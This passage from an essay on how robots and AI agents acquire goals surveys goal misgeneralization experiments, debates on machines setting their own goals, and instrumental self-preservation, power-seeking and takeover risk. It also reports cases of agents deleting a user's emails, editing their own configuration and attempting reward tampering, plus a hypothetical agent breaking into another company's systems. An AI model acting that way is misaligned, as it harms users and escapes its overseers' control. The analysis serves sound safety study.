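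Language also lets an agent set goals beyond the situations it has already met. An agent that knows "pick up the apple" and "slide the carrot" can recombine the words to form the goal "pick up the carrot". Teodorescu and colleagues point out that this also produces many impossible goals, so the agent needs a rule for choosing which goals to pursue. Designers can add other restrictions, as they did with AutoRT's written rules, which a later section covers.

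RATS chooses its goals from a list generated by a language model, and that list reflects human habits. The choice still depends on the robot's own record of successes and failures, and no person picked the tissue box. But the model is unlikely to generate a task that people never do or write about, even if the arm would learn a great deal from it.

This resemblance may also explain part of RATS's success. The benchmarks test household tasks that people devised, and a language model trained on human text is good at predicting such tasks. Practising human-like goals helps prepare a robot for human requests. The results don't show how well the method would prepare a robot for work that people have rarely described.

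## When the goal a system learns is not the one intended

RATS picked the tissue box by applying a rule to its own record of successes. A system can also end up with a goal that neither a person nor a selection rule picked. Training keeps parameters that score well, and two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation score equally well. The difference shows only in a new situation where the two goals call for different actions.

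Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example that needs no neural network. An assistant program learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. It gives every flight the score

w₁ · cost + w₂ · stops + w₃ · night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it looks for weights that give the highest scores to the flights Alice chose. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In one recorded choice, she took a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7. She turned down a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights score these at −10, −12 and −13, so they explain the choice. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 give 9, 1 and 3, which explains it just as well, and they also fit the other recorded choice.

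An assistant with the second set of weights behaves as if Alice liked expensive night flights. Suppose it has to choose between a non-stop day flight priced at 4 and a non-stop night flight priced at 8. It scores the day flight at 4 and the night flight at 10, so it books the night flight. Under Alice's own weights, the day flight scores −4 and the night flight −11, so she would prefer the day flight.

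### Incompetence, bad rewards and misgeneralized goals

In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It differs from two more familiar failures:

| Failure | Example with the cup | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The arm drops the cup or gets stuck | Low |
| Badly written reward | The arm lifts the cup again and again because lifting earns credit | High |
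| Goal misgeneralization | Someone moves the shelf, and the arm carries the cup smoothly to where the shelf used to be | High in training, low now |

In goal misgeneralization, the reward formula is correct, but the training situations didn't make clear what it was meant to reward. Designers therefore can't find the problem by looking for a mistake in the formula, as they can when the reward is badly written.

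Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which rules out failures caused by a lack of skill. They provisionally define a system as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it succeed.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place.

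The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Sometimes it touched the coin on the way. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so these successes were probably accidents. Unlike the original agent, theirs had memory, in the form of an LSTM, so memory doesn't prevent the problem.

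In a further test, reported in a later version of the paper, Koch and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, which contradicts the plausible description of its learned goal as "reach the end of the level". The system's critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates at the wall. These estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible, so the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

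Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of the levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it, though they plot the results without giving exact rates. In Shah and colleagues' version, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere in the level.

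Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to move right because this is a simple rule for choosing actions. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, so no simple rule based on position would work. They then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It went to the star, except when it got stuck in a corner. Going to the star is a mistake if the designers wanted an agent that collects gems, but nothing in the training showed that shape mattered more than colour.

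### Collecting keys that open nothing

In a third game, the agent walks through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. Koch and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

If a training maze has five keys and ten chests, every key is worth finding, because each one opens a chest. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, half the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all ten keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the edge of the screen.

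Keys were an instrumental goal, useful only for opening chests, but the agent behaved as if they were valuable in themselves. Koch and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn to pursue because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards. Unlike going to the coin's fixed position, collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for the real goal, but it worked well enough in training.

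### A guide who is always wrong

In the case closest to imitation, an agent learned to follow a guide. Shah and colleagues found this case in an existing research project, which nobody had designed to show this failure. The agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It earns points for visiting the spheres in the right order, which changes from game to game, and loses points for visiting one out of order. In many training games, an expert bot walked the correct route and sometimes disappeared partway. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and carry on alone.

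Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept losing points, even though its observations included the rewards it had already received. It did far worse than if it had moved randomly or done nothing, which would usually have earned 0 or 1 point.

During training, the expert always visited the spheres in the correct order, so the goals "follow the expert" and "visit the spheres in the right order" required the same movements and earned the same points. Only games in which following the expert lost points could have separated the two goals, and training included none. The expert was absent from some of the training, and the agent could then use its rewards to search for the order, but those games gave it no practice in leaving an expert that chose the wrong spheres.

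Training may also have encouraged the agent to follow the expert by requiring its network to predict where the expert was relative to the agent, although the agent got no reward for staying close.

### The same ambiguity in a cloned controller

Demonstrations of putting a cup on a shelf fit more than one goal. Suppose an operator records 200 of them with the shelf always 60 cm from the arm. A system could learn to release the cup over the shelf, wherever the shelf is, or to release it 60 cm from the arm. Both rules match every recording, so both have a loss of 0.

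Someone then moves the shelf 20 cm further away. An arm that follows the second rule picks up the cup, carries it steadily to the old spot and drops it in front of the shelf. Ten extra recordings with the shelf in its new place would have exposed the problem. The second rule is 20 cm off in each of them, so its mean squared error over all 210 recordings is 10 × 400 / 210, or about 19, while the first rule's error is still 0. Causal confusion, as in the car that brakes because its dashboard light is on, also arises when two explanations fit the same recordings.

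### Robot models that reach for the old place

Large robot models make similar mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six vision-language-action models on five simulated tasks in which an arm picks up a named object. They swapped the positions of that object and another, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training, even though a different object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the right object in 42 of 200 trials.

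The arm could have gone to the old place because of the familiar scene or the familiar instruction. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models moved the arm to the location used in the scene's original task, as if the instruction had not changed. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and in most trials π0.5, moved it to where the requested object had been in its own training task. The instruction affected these three models mainly by selecting a location from training.

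In π0.5, the network still locates the object. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly its internal signals for the object's name were linked to each part of the camera image, and found that the link followed the object to its new position. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the movement: one through the image, where the name is matched to an object, and one directly from the words to the actions.

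Under the stricter count used for this test, the unmodified model succeeded in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When every object was in its training position, the model reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. Both routes point to the same place in the demonstrations, so training does little to favor the one that would still work after an object is moved.

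Models can also complete the wrong task from start to finish. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave models new but feasible instructions in familiar simulated scenes. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, completed the instructed task in 0.4 per cent of trials and the scene's original training task in 78.6 per cent. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2 and 60.9 per cent. On one set of these tasks, removing the object used in the original task raised the average success rate of three models from 20 to 40 per cent. The models therefore had some of the skill they needed, so these failures are close to Shah and colleagues' definition.

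One likely cause is that a model can often do well in training without using the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on camera images alone succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that also received instructions.

### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A sceptic could say that all these systems simply generalised wrongly, and that talk of goals makes an ordinary error sound intentional. Shah and colleagues invite this objection by attributing goals to image classifiers. If a program labels any animal in the snow as a wolf, they say it has the goal of detecting snow, which adds little to saying that it relies on the wrong feature. Like Dennett, they attribute a goal to a system when doing so fits its behaviour, and they don't claim that the system needs a desire or an internal description of its goal.

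Their main reply is that a competent system does more damage when its goal is wrong. The agent that followed the anti-expert lost many points because it was good at crossing the landscape and keeping up. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map, which did much less damage. Koch and colleagues argue further that incompetence can only cause accidents, while a capable system with the wrong goal can do unlimited harm. Their example of an accident is a self-driving car that fails to brake, so incompetence can be deadly too. But a system that can plan around obstacles can also get further toward a wrong goal before anything stops it.

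Thinking of a system as having a goal can also help predict what it will do next. Someone who thinks of the CoinRun agent as heading for the end of the level will correctly expect it to jump over a new obstacle and run past a coin, but will wrongly expect it to stop at the permeable wall. π0.5 is hard to describe as having a single wrong goal, because two influences pull its arm towards different places. The term is therefore more useful for recognising a dangerous kind of failure than for explaining what happens inside the network.

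Shah and colleagues also imagine a much more capable system that behaves well in training only because it knows that people might otherwise shut it down. None of these experiments tests that possibility. They also don't show how common goal misgeneralization is, because researchers designed many of the examples to produce it.

### What the remedies achieved

The best-supported remedy is to vary the training situations so that the intended goal and its substitutes require different actions. This worked in CoinRun and in a small game where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. Shields protect the agent from the monsters but earn no reward. Shah and colleagues trained one agent in games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained in games of 100 steps,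 which included a period without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in games of 200 steps.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tried this on a physical arm controlled by π0. In their recordings, one camera position always went with one object and its instruction, and a second position with another object and its instruction. The trained model tended to choose the task by the camera position, and its success rate was only 0.2 when they swapped the pairings. They then added recordings of a third object from both positions. The camera position no longer determined the task, so the model had to use the instruction, and its success rate with the swapped pairings rose to 0.75. Adding computer-generated images of each scene from the other camera position instead raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.55.

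More variety doesn't always help. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success on new pairings of task and position fell to zero, because each position still identified the task.

It is also possible to correct a model while it runs, without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues did this for π0.5, which is a flow controller. At each flow step, they replaced the predicted direction v with

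v + a · v_g − b · v_d

Here v_g is the change in v from matching object names to the image, and v_d is the change from the direct route between words and actions. The researchers measured each by blocking its route and comparing the predictions. With a = 5 and b = 1, the correction strengthens v_g and removes v_d.

On the LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped objects, this correction raised the success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, while success on the original tasks fell from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. It didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, probably because the model didn't reliably connect that name with the object. A method that requires retraining reached 54.8 per cent on the swapped objects. Fang and colleagues had proposed a simpler correction that strengthens the influence of the whole instruction. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, success with swapped objects barely changed, at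 16.4 per cent, and success on the original tasks fell to 87.7 per cent, perhaps because the simpler method amplifies both the helpful and the harmful route.

Shah and colleagues also discuss training several models and asking a person whenever they disagree, much as SAFE-CHEM switches to hand-written rules when its networks disagree. This could catch an ambiguous goal if the models learned different versions of it. In CoinRun, however, they might all learn to run right, leaving no disagreement to detect. Varied training data have a similar weakness, because designers have to guess which features of the training situations might change later.

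## Arguments for and against letting machines set their own goals

In the failures described in the previous section, people had chosen a goal and the system learned a different one. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at an event of the Spanish bank BBVA, objects to human-chosen goals for another reason. He thinks they limit how intelligent a machine can become:

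1. Babies learn how the world works mainly from experiments they invent, and "rather little from the parents".
2. Machines that only imitate people learn no more than people have taught them.
3. Machines without the freedom to set their own goals will therefore not become as smart as machines that have it.

He mostly implies the second step, by contrasting machines that "slavishly imitate" people with machines that behave like little scientists. He also leaves out machines that find their own way to reach a goal people gave them.

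### What babies choose for themselves

Babies experiment, and a curiosity reward helped the simulated robots at OIST learn faster. But children also learn a great deal from adults, including their native language. Schmidhuber offers no evidence that parents teach so little. Later in the same talk, he says that people are "super biased towards the training data they receive", meaning their experiences as children.

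A baby doesn't choose to dislike hunger or pain, and Schmidhuber describes robots in the same way. Their designers install sensors that signal pain when the robot hits an obstacle or runs low on power, and pleasure when its battery charges. They program the robot to get as much pleasure and as little pain as possible over its lifetime. The robot has to work out how to reach the charging station, but it doesn't decide whether an empty battery is bad.

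In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber says that people evolved to be curious because curiosity helped them survive, and that evolution weeded out those who were too curious. He also suggests that a general problem solver would discover the value of curiosity while working on problems set by people. If so, a machine could become curious without being free to choose its final goals.

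### Can a machine surpass the people it learns from?

A controller trained by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, according to *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The knot-tying network of 2006 would be an exception if it outperformed surgeons, as claimed, but no measurements supported that claim.

One of Schmidhuber's own examples is a better exception. In 2011, his team trained a network on labelled images of traffic signs, and it recognised the signs more accurately than people did. This can happen when the labels are more reliable than a typical person's judgement. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, add that a machine that only imitates human thinking could still surpass people by running many copies of itself that exchange information quickly.

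A machine can also improve without copying anyone. Schmidhuber mentions chess, where the best player has been a machine since 1997. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games. In both cases, people set the goal of winning.

Schmidhuber could reply that a chess program is good at only one thing. He says in the talk that no robot can do what a twelve-year-old can do with a football, and that no machine yet surpasses people at nearly everything. We therefore can't tell from games whether a general intelligence needs to choose its own goals. But they show that a machine with a fixed goal can at least match people at its task. Robots that start from demonstrations and then practise are a closer test of his argument.

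### Improving on demonstrations without choosing a goal

π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0. Amin and colleagues trained it with a method they call Recap:

1. The controller first learns a task from demonstrations.
2. Robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
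3. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
4. The computer uses these predictions to rate every action in the recordings.
5. The controller trains on all the recordings, including failures, with an extra line of text that marks each action as good or bad. Human corrections always count as good.
6. When the robot runs, the extra line always asks for good actions.

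The rating in step 4 is the action's advantage:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here r is the reward, −1 for every step before the end, and V is the predicted value of an observation, roughly minus the number of steps remaining. Suppose the network predicts 200 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. An action counts as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task.

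This is a relative of Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning, which also makes the desired quality of behaviour an input to the controller, and Amin and colleagues cite it. Three of their experiments, each with two rounds of practice, had these results:

| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300, without human corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
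| Assemble cardboard boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with them | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

The gains were larger for making espresso and folding button-up shirts. Compared with a version that had learned these tasks from demonstrations, the final model more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It also made espresso for 13 hours without a break. A newer model from the company, π0.7, followed in April 2026, according to the tutorial *From π0 to π0.7*.

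These robots improved on what they had learned by imitation, but people chose every task and decided what counted as success. The main comparisons are between versions of the model, so they don't show that it works faster than a person steering the same arms. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round of practice and rose only after the second, so practice didn't help steadily.

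Amin and colleagues list limitations that still lend some support to Schmidhuber's view. They describe their robots' exploration as fairly naive, because it depends on random variation and human corrections to find new solutions. This works when demonstrations have already taught the robot to act sensibly, but a robot that invents its own exercises might do better at a task that nobody can demonstrate.

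### Free practice or free final goals?

A system that chooses its own practice goals may still have a fixed final goal by which its results are judged. The experiments with self-chosen practice support letting a system choose its practice goals. RATS, for example, benefited more from tasks it had chosen than from random ones, but it chose them by a fixed rule written by people.

None of the robots in those experiments replaced its final standard, so the experiments provide no evidence that doing so makes a system more capable. It isn't clear why it would. If a robot arm stops favouring tasks at which it is improving and starts favouring quiet ones, it may become very good at being quiet, but it will probably put fewer cups on shelves.

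In Schmidhuber's own example of a useful robot, a person chooses the task and the robot is free only to experiment with how to do it. He imagines, in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, showing a robot how to assemble a smartphone. The robot learns to imitate him and then finds faster ways to do the job. Once it has, he stops its learning algorithm, which ends its experimenting, before he makes a million copies and sells them.

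The engineer Ali Minai makes a stronger case for letting machines set their own goals. In *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that even a robot waiter would need creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue goals it has generated itself. People can't anticipate everything that happens in a restaurant, so a waiter that needed constant instructions would be worse than useless.

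This is a good argument for letting a robot choose its own subgoals. If a glass breaks, the robot has to decide to sweep up the pieces before someone steps on them, but it can do that to serve a goal its owner gave it. Minai extends the argument to final goals partly by defining general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf. He adds that any such agent needs drives, including self-preservation. By this definition, a machine that did everything people asked but had no interests of its own wouldn't be generally intelligent, however capable it was.

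Minai argues that the abilities that make a machine that sets its own goals useful would also let it deceive, disobey and do harm, and that lifelong learning could gradually erase the good behaviour it started with. He thinks the most we can expect is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as we expect from decent people and trained animals.

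### Why Schmidhuber expects machines to leave people alone

Schmidhuber is more relaxed about machines with their own final goals. In the talk, he predicts that they will first solve many problems that matter to people, then move to outer space, where most of the physical resources are, and build more robots and larger AIs there. In the podcast interview, he says that the rest of the solar system receives two billion times more solar energy than the Earth.

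He also expects the machines to be fascinated at first by life and by the civilisation that created them, but to lose interest in people once they understand these things. Their most interesting sources of information will then be other machines. He calls this a kind of protection through lack of interest. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he compared people to ants. He said we don't kill ants just because we are smarter than they are, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

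### The argument from instrumental goals

Some instrumental goals, such as collecting keys to open chests, help with only one task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that others are useful for almost any final goal, so very different machines would tend to pursue them. Bengio and colleagues build on this argument and name self-preservation and the pursuit of power as the dangerous examples. The argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

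This argument assumes a system that plans by predicting the effects of possible actions and picking those that serve its goal. A robot arm trained to reproduce a demonstrator's movements doesn't plan in this way, so the argument hardly applies to it. The argument applies more strongly as systems plan further ahead and have more ways to act.

It also assumes that staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal. A robot arm without power can't put any cups away, for example. Schmidhuber accepts this premise, since he expects machines to seek matter and energy whatever their other goals are. The premise is weaker for small goals, because a machine that has to put away one cup by noon gains very little from extra resources.

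The argument also depends on machines coming into conflict with people, who own most of the resources on Earth and can switch machines off. Schmidhuber's prediction about space is meant to remove this conflict, and his figure for solar energy supports it reasonably well. A machine that could collect all of the Sun's energy would gain only about one part in two billion from the Earth's share. It would lose almost nothing by leaving people alone, so even a slight preference for doing so would be enough.

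But a machine with no such preference would still gain by taking the Earth's share. It would also depend entirely on the Earth until it had a working base in space, because its first rockets and factories would need metal and electricity from here. People could still stop it during this period, which is when a conflict seems most likely, and Schmidhuber's argument doesn't cover it. The machines also wouldn't all have to leave. He expects trillions of different types to compete with each other, and some might do better by staying.

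The last premise is that the machine's goal doesn't give people enough weight to protect them. Bengio and colleagues think this could easily happen. Nobody can write down the difference between right and wrong for every possible case, and even a well-written goal can lead a system to learn a different one, as happened in CoinRun. A machine that lost interest in people could still harm them, just as someone who builds a house on an ants' nest kills the ants without having any interest in them. By Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity, a machine also gets no more reward from studying what it already understands, so it would have no reason to preserve people as something to study. People might not be safe while the machine is still fascinated by them either, because he says that curious machines learn through experiments.

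His reassurance is therefore weaker than the argument it is meant to answer. That argument shows how a disaster could happen, but not how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood is very hard to determine, and they rely on the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when the possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown.

Goals that people choose can also lead to dangerous instrumental goals, so forbidding machines to choose their own final goals wouldn't remove the danger. But letting machines choose adds another problem, because people can't examine a final goal before the machine adopts it.

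### A scientist that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by building systems that don't pursue goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories from data and give the probability that an answer is true. People could use it for research, or to check the actions an ordinary AI agent proposes. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could also help researchers choose between possible experiments by predicting their results.

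Schmidhuber has wanted since his youth to build an artificial scientist, and he thinks it must be free to pose its own questions. But in one example from his talk, which is closer to Bengio's idea, people choose what to look for and a network helps choose the experiments. The network first learns to predict the products of chemical reactions. Researchers then run it backwards, asking which ingredients, temperature and pressure would give a substance that captures carbon dioxide twice as well as the best one known. If the suggested experiment fails, the result becomes another training example.

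The best reply to Bengio and colleagues is that many jobs require action. A system that only answers questions can't carry a cup to a shelf. Someone has to connect it to an arm and let its predictions control the arm, and the combined system may then be an agent. The proposal seems better suited to research and to checking robots than to controlling them.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

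Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, take a firmer position. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They divide agents into five levels, according to how much of a program the AI model controls. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the robot arm:

| Level | What the model controls | Example with the cup |
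|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | It describes the cup, and a person steers the arm |
| Router | Which branch of the program runs | It picks the cup program or the plate program |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | It picks "grasp" and supplies the cup's position |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | It grasps, lifts and retries until it judges the task complete |
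| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own program to move the arm |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" sorts the benefits and risks of agents under 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, using claims from product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and research. It concludes that risks to people increase as they give up control to agents. Its main safety concerns are that individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm, and that an agent able to write its own code might get around the limits people set. As a warning, it describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

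An agent's level on the paper's scale doesn't depend on who chooses the goals. In OpenAI's self-play experiments with a robot arm, the agent that set tasks for another agent wrote no code, so it would be far from the top level. An agent that writes and runs its own code to carry out a person's instruction could reach the top level without choosing any final goal. RATS chooses goals and also writes and runs its own code, although it works with ready-made functions and an automatic checker. The paper is therefore more an argument for keeping control over what machines can do than an argument about whose goals they pursue.

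Mitchell and colleagues say they see no clear benefit in full autonomy, but this doesn't fit well with their own analysis, in which agents become more helpful at each higher level of autonomy. A better objection is that human control can also cause deaths. Schmidhuber gives the example of the airbag, which deploys without human approval. Airbags occasionally kill people, but they prevent many more deaths, so countries made them compulsory. π∗0.6 sends its arms 50 commands a second, too many for a supervisor to approve each one. But neither an airbag nor π∗0.6 can write new programs for itself, so these examples support autonomy within fixed limits. Mitchell and colleagues also accept this, and recommend partly autonomous systems that people can override.

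### Is there an "us" to decide?

A rule against fully autonomous agents would need someone to make and enforce it. When an audience member asked Schmidhuber how to prevent malicious use of AI, he replied that "we cannot prevent that, because there is no 'us,' the humans". He said there are only eight billion people with different opinions about what is good for them, and some of them are fighting each other. He expects the great powers to keep developing AI weapons because each fears that the others will. But he sees a bias towards useful AI, because most companies have to make products that people want to buy.

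This is a plausible description of an arms race, but it goes too far as a reason to think that nobody can set limits. Airbags are a good counterexample, because Spain could require them in cars without its drivers, carmakers and officials first agreeing on what a good life is. Schmidhuber also notes in the talk that medical regulators won't let AI systems take over from doctors without testing. Minai agrees with him that no single set of human values exists, but still proposes a standard that nearly everyone could accept.

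If there is no "us" that can decide whether to withhold freedom from machines or grant it, a particular company or laboratory will decide, and other people will bear some of the risk. A customer's willingness to pay protects the customer better than it protects everyone else. The remark that there is no "us" also makes Schmidhuber's prediction about space less comforting, because if nobody can stop people from building AI for war, some machines will have goals that keep them on Earth and set them against people.

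### The risks of endless novelty

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, are concerned with systems that keep producing something new. They define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict it. Let M_t be what the observer knows at time t, A a later behaviour or product of the system, and L the size of the error in predicting it. The system is novel if, for any later time t′, there is a still later time t∗ with

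E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t∗)]

If the observer stops learning at any point, something later will always be harder to predict. The system must also be learnable, which means that watching it for longer improves the predictions.

Suppose a supervisor watches a robot for 100 days and can then predict its activities with an error of 10 per cent on day 101 but 40 per cent on day 1,000. The robot is novel because her error grows the further ahead she predicts. If watching until day 900 would have reduced the error for day 1,000 to 15 per cent, the robot is also learnable. A robot that flailed at random would be unpredictable but not learnable.

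Sheth and colleagues identify seven risks:

| Risk | How continual novelty contributes |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Later behaviour resembles less and less of what people have observed |
| Loss of control | Rules that suited the system's old skills may not suit its new ones |
| Changing alignment | Behaviour that people judged acceptable may not stay that way |
| Poor traceability | Small early differences grow, so people can't easily reproduce or explain an outcome |
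| Wasted resources | Nobody knows when a useful result will appear, or whether one will |
| Harm to society | New results may arrive faster than institutions can deal with them, and it is hard to say who is responsible |
| Unavoidable trade-offs | More speed and more novelty come at the expense of safety |

FunSearch illustrates how much computation open-ended systems can require: it needed about a million iterations to find a better method of packing items into bins. OpenClaw, a software agent, provides two examples of lost control. In one reported case, an agent working on a user's email had been told to ask before acting. When its memory filled up, the program compressed the contents and lost this instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration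 file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Neither agent was fully open-ended, so these cases show what can go wrong with long-running agents in general. A robot with a compressed memory could lose a safety instruction in the same way.

The definition measures how surprising a system is, not how harmful it is. PowerPlay kept inventing new ways to look at a photograph, all of them harmless. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment. They also accept freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine, so their demand is less sweeping than their paper's title suggests. However, they overstate the contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning. They say a fixed reward gives people a basis for predicting behaviour, but the CoinRun agent had a fixed reward and still surprised its designers.

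The best reply to them is that people can separate exploration from deployment. A robot can practise freely in simulation, after which its designers stop the learning, test the result and deploy only that. RATS worked this way in its tests, with a frozen library of skills. The deployed system is then no longer open-ended, which removes much of the problem of behaviour that keeps changing after the test. The reply doesn't help with robots that keep learning in people's homes, or with practice that can affect the outside world. Those cases need other safeguards, which the next section covers.

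### Harm as a means to a given goal

Suppose a company tests AI agents on computer security, and the agents break into another company's systems to find out how the test's scoring program works. Bengio and colleagues describe a related danger, reward tampering, in which a system gains control of the mechanism that rewards it. They report that a leading AI developer has already seen one model try this and fail.

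The break-in would be a subgoal that the agents chose as a means to a goal they were given. People set the test, and an agent that knows how the scoring works is more likely to score well. If training had led the agents to pursue the score instead of the task it was meant to measure, the break-in would also be a case of goal misgeneralization. Neither explanation requires the agents to have chosen a new final goal.

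The example illustrates how an instrumental goal can cause harm even when people have chosen the task, and why Mitchell and colleagues want to limit what agents can do, whoever sets their goals. Schmidhuber's reassurance wouldn't protect the second company, because the agents wouldn't need to be interested in people, only in something useful nearby that belonged to someone else. An invented case can't show how often real agents would behave this way, or whether freely chosen goals would make them more dangerous.

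## Limits on robots that choose their own tasks

A robot that practises only in simulation can't injure anyone. If it practises in an office kitchen, the tasks it proposes can involve knives, hot drinks and people. Designers can limit such a robot at four points:

| Where the limit acts | Example with the cup | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The prompt tells a language model not to propose tasks that involve people | Many bad ideas, before anything moves | Cases where the model doesn't follow its prompt |
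| Choice | A separate check rejects "give the child the boiling tea" | Tasks that are dangerous as worded | Tasks that become dangerous later, as when a child reaches for the cup |
| Movement | The arm stops when the force on a joint is too high | Hard collisions, whatever the task | Harm without force, such as a burn from spilled tea |
| Learning | People test an updated controller before the robot uses it | New behaviour that fails the test | Changes that the test doesn't cover |

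*Towards Agentic Robots*, a 2026 survey, lists existing tools for several of these points. RoboGuard checks plans that a language model writes, RoboSafe checks proposed actions, and CORE filters the controller's commands.

### AutoRT: a fleet that proposed its own tasks

The largest trial of such limits described here is from Google DeepMind. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, let a fleet of one-armed mobile robots explore offices, kitchens and cafeterias and propose things to do there. Each attempt went like this:

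1. The robot drives to a place with objects in view.
2. A vision-language model describes the scene and names five objects.
3. A language model receives the description and a list of rules, and proposes tasks.
4. A language model receives the rules again and checks each task. It either rejects the task with a reason or assigns it to a simple picking program, to the learned controller RT-2, or to a person steering the arm remotely.
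5. The computer picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.

Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts in four buildings, with more than 20 running at once at peak. The picking program made 73,293 of the attempts and succeeded in 21 per cent. People steering the arm succeeded in 82 per cent of 3,060 attempts, and RT-2 in 4.7 per cent of 936. Without a person steering, the robots were therefore mostly trying to pick things up, which limited the harm a bad proposal could do.

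Ahn and colleagues call their rules a robot constitution. The most general rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: a robot may not injure a human being, must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first rule, and must obey people unless this conflicts with either. Asimov put obedience above self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because people might ask for tasks that would endanger the robots. More specific rules exclude tasks that involve living things, sharp or electrical objects, or anything heavier than a book, and tasks that require two arms.

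### How well the filter worked

Ahn and colleagues tested the filter on all 259 tasks that the language model proposed in 64 scenes, 31 of which they judged unsafe or impossible for the robot. The filter rejected 17 of the 31, or 55 per cent. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its rejections were mistakes, though Ahn and colleagues prefer too many rejections to too few. Filtering raised the share of acceptable tasks from 88 to 93 per cent.

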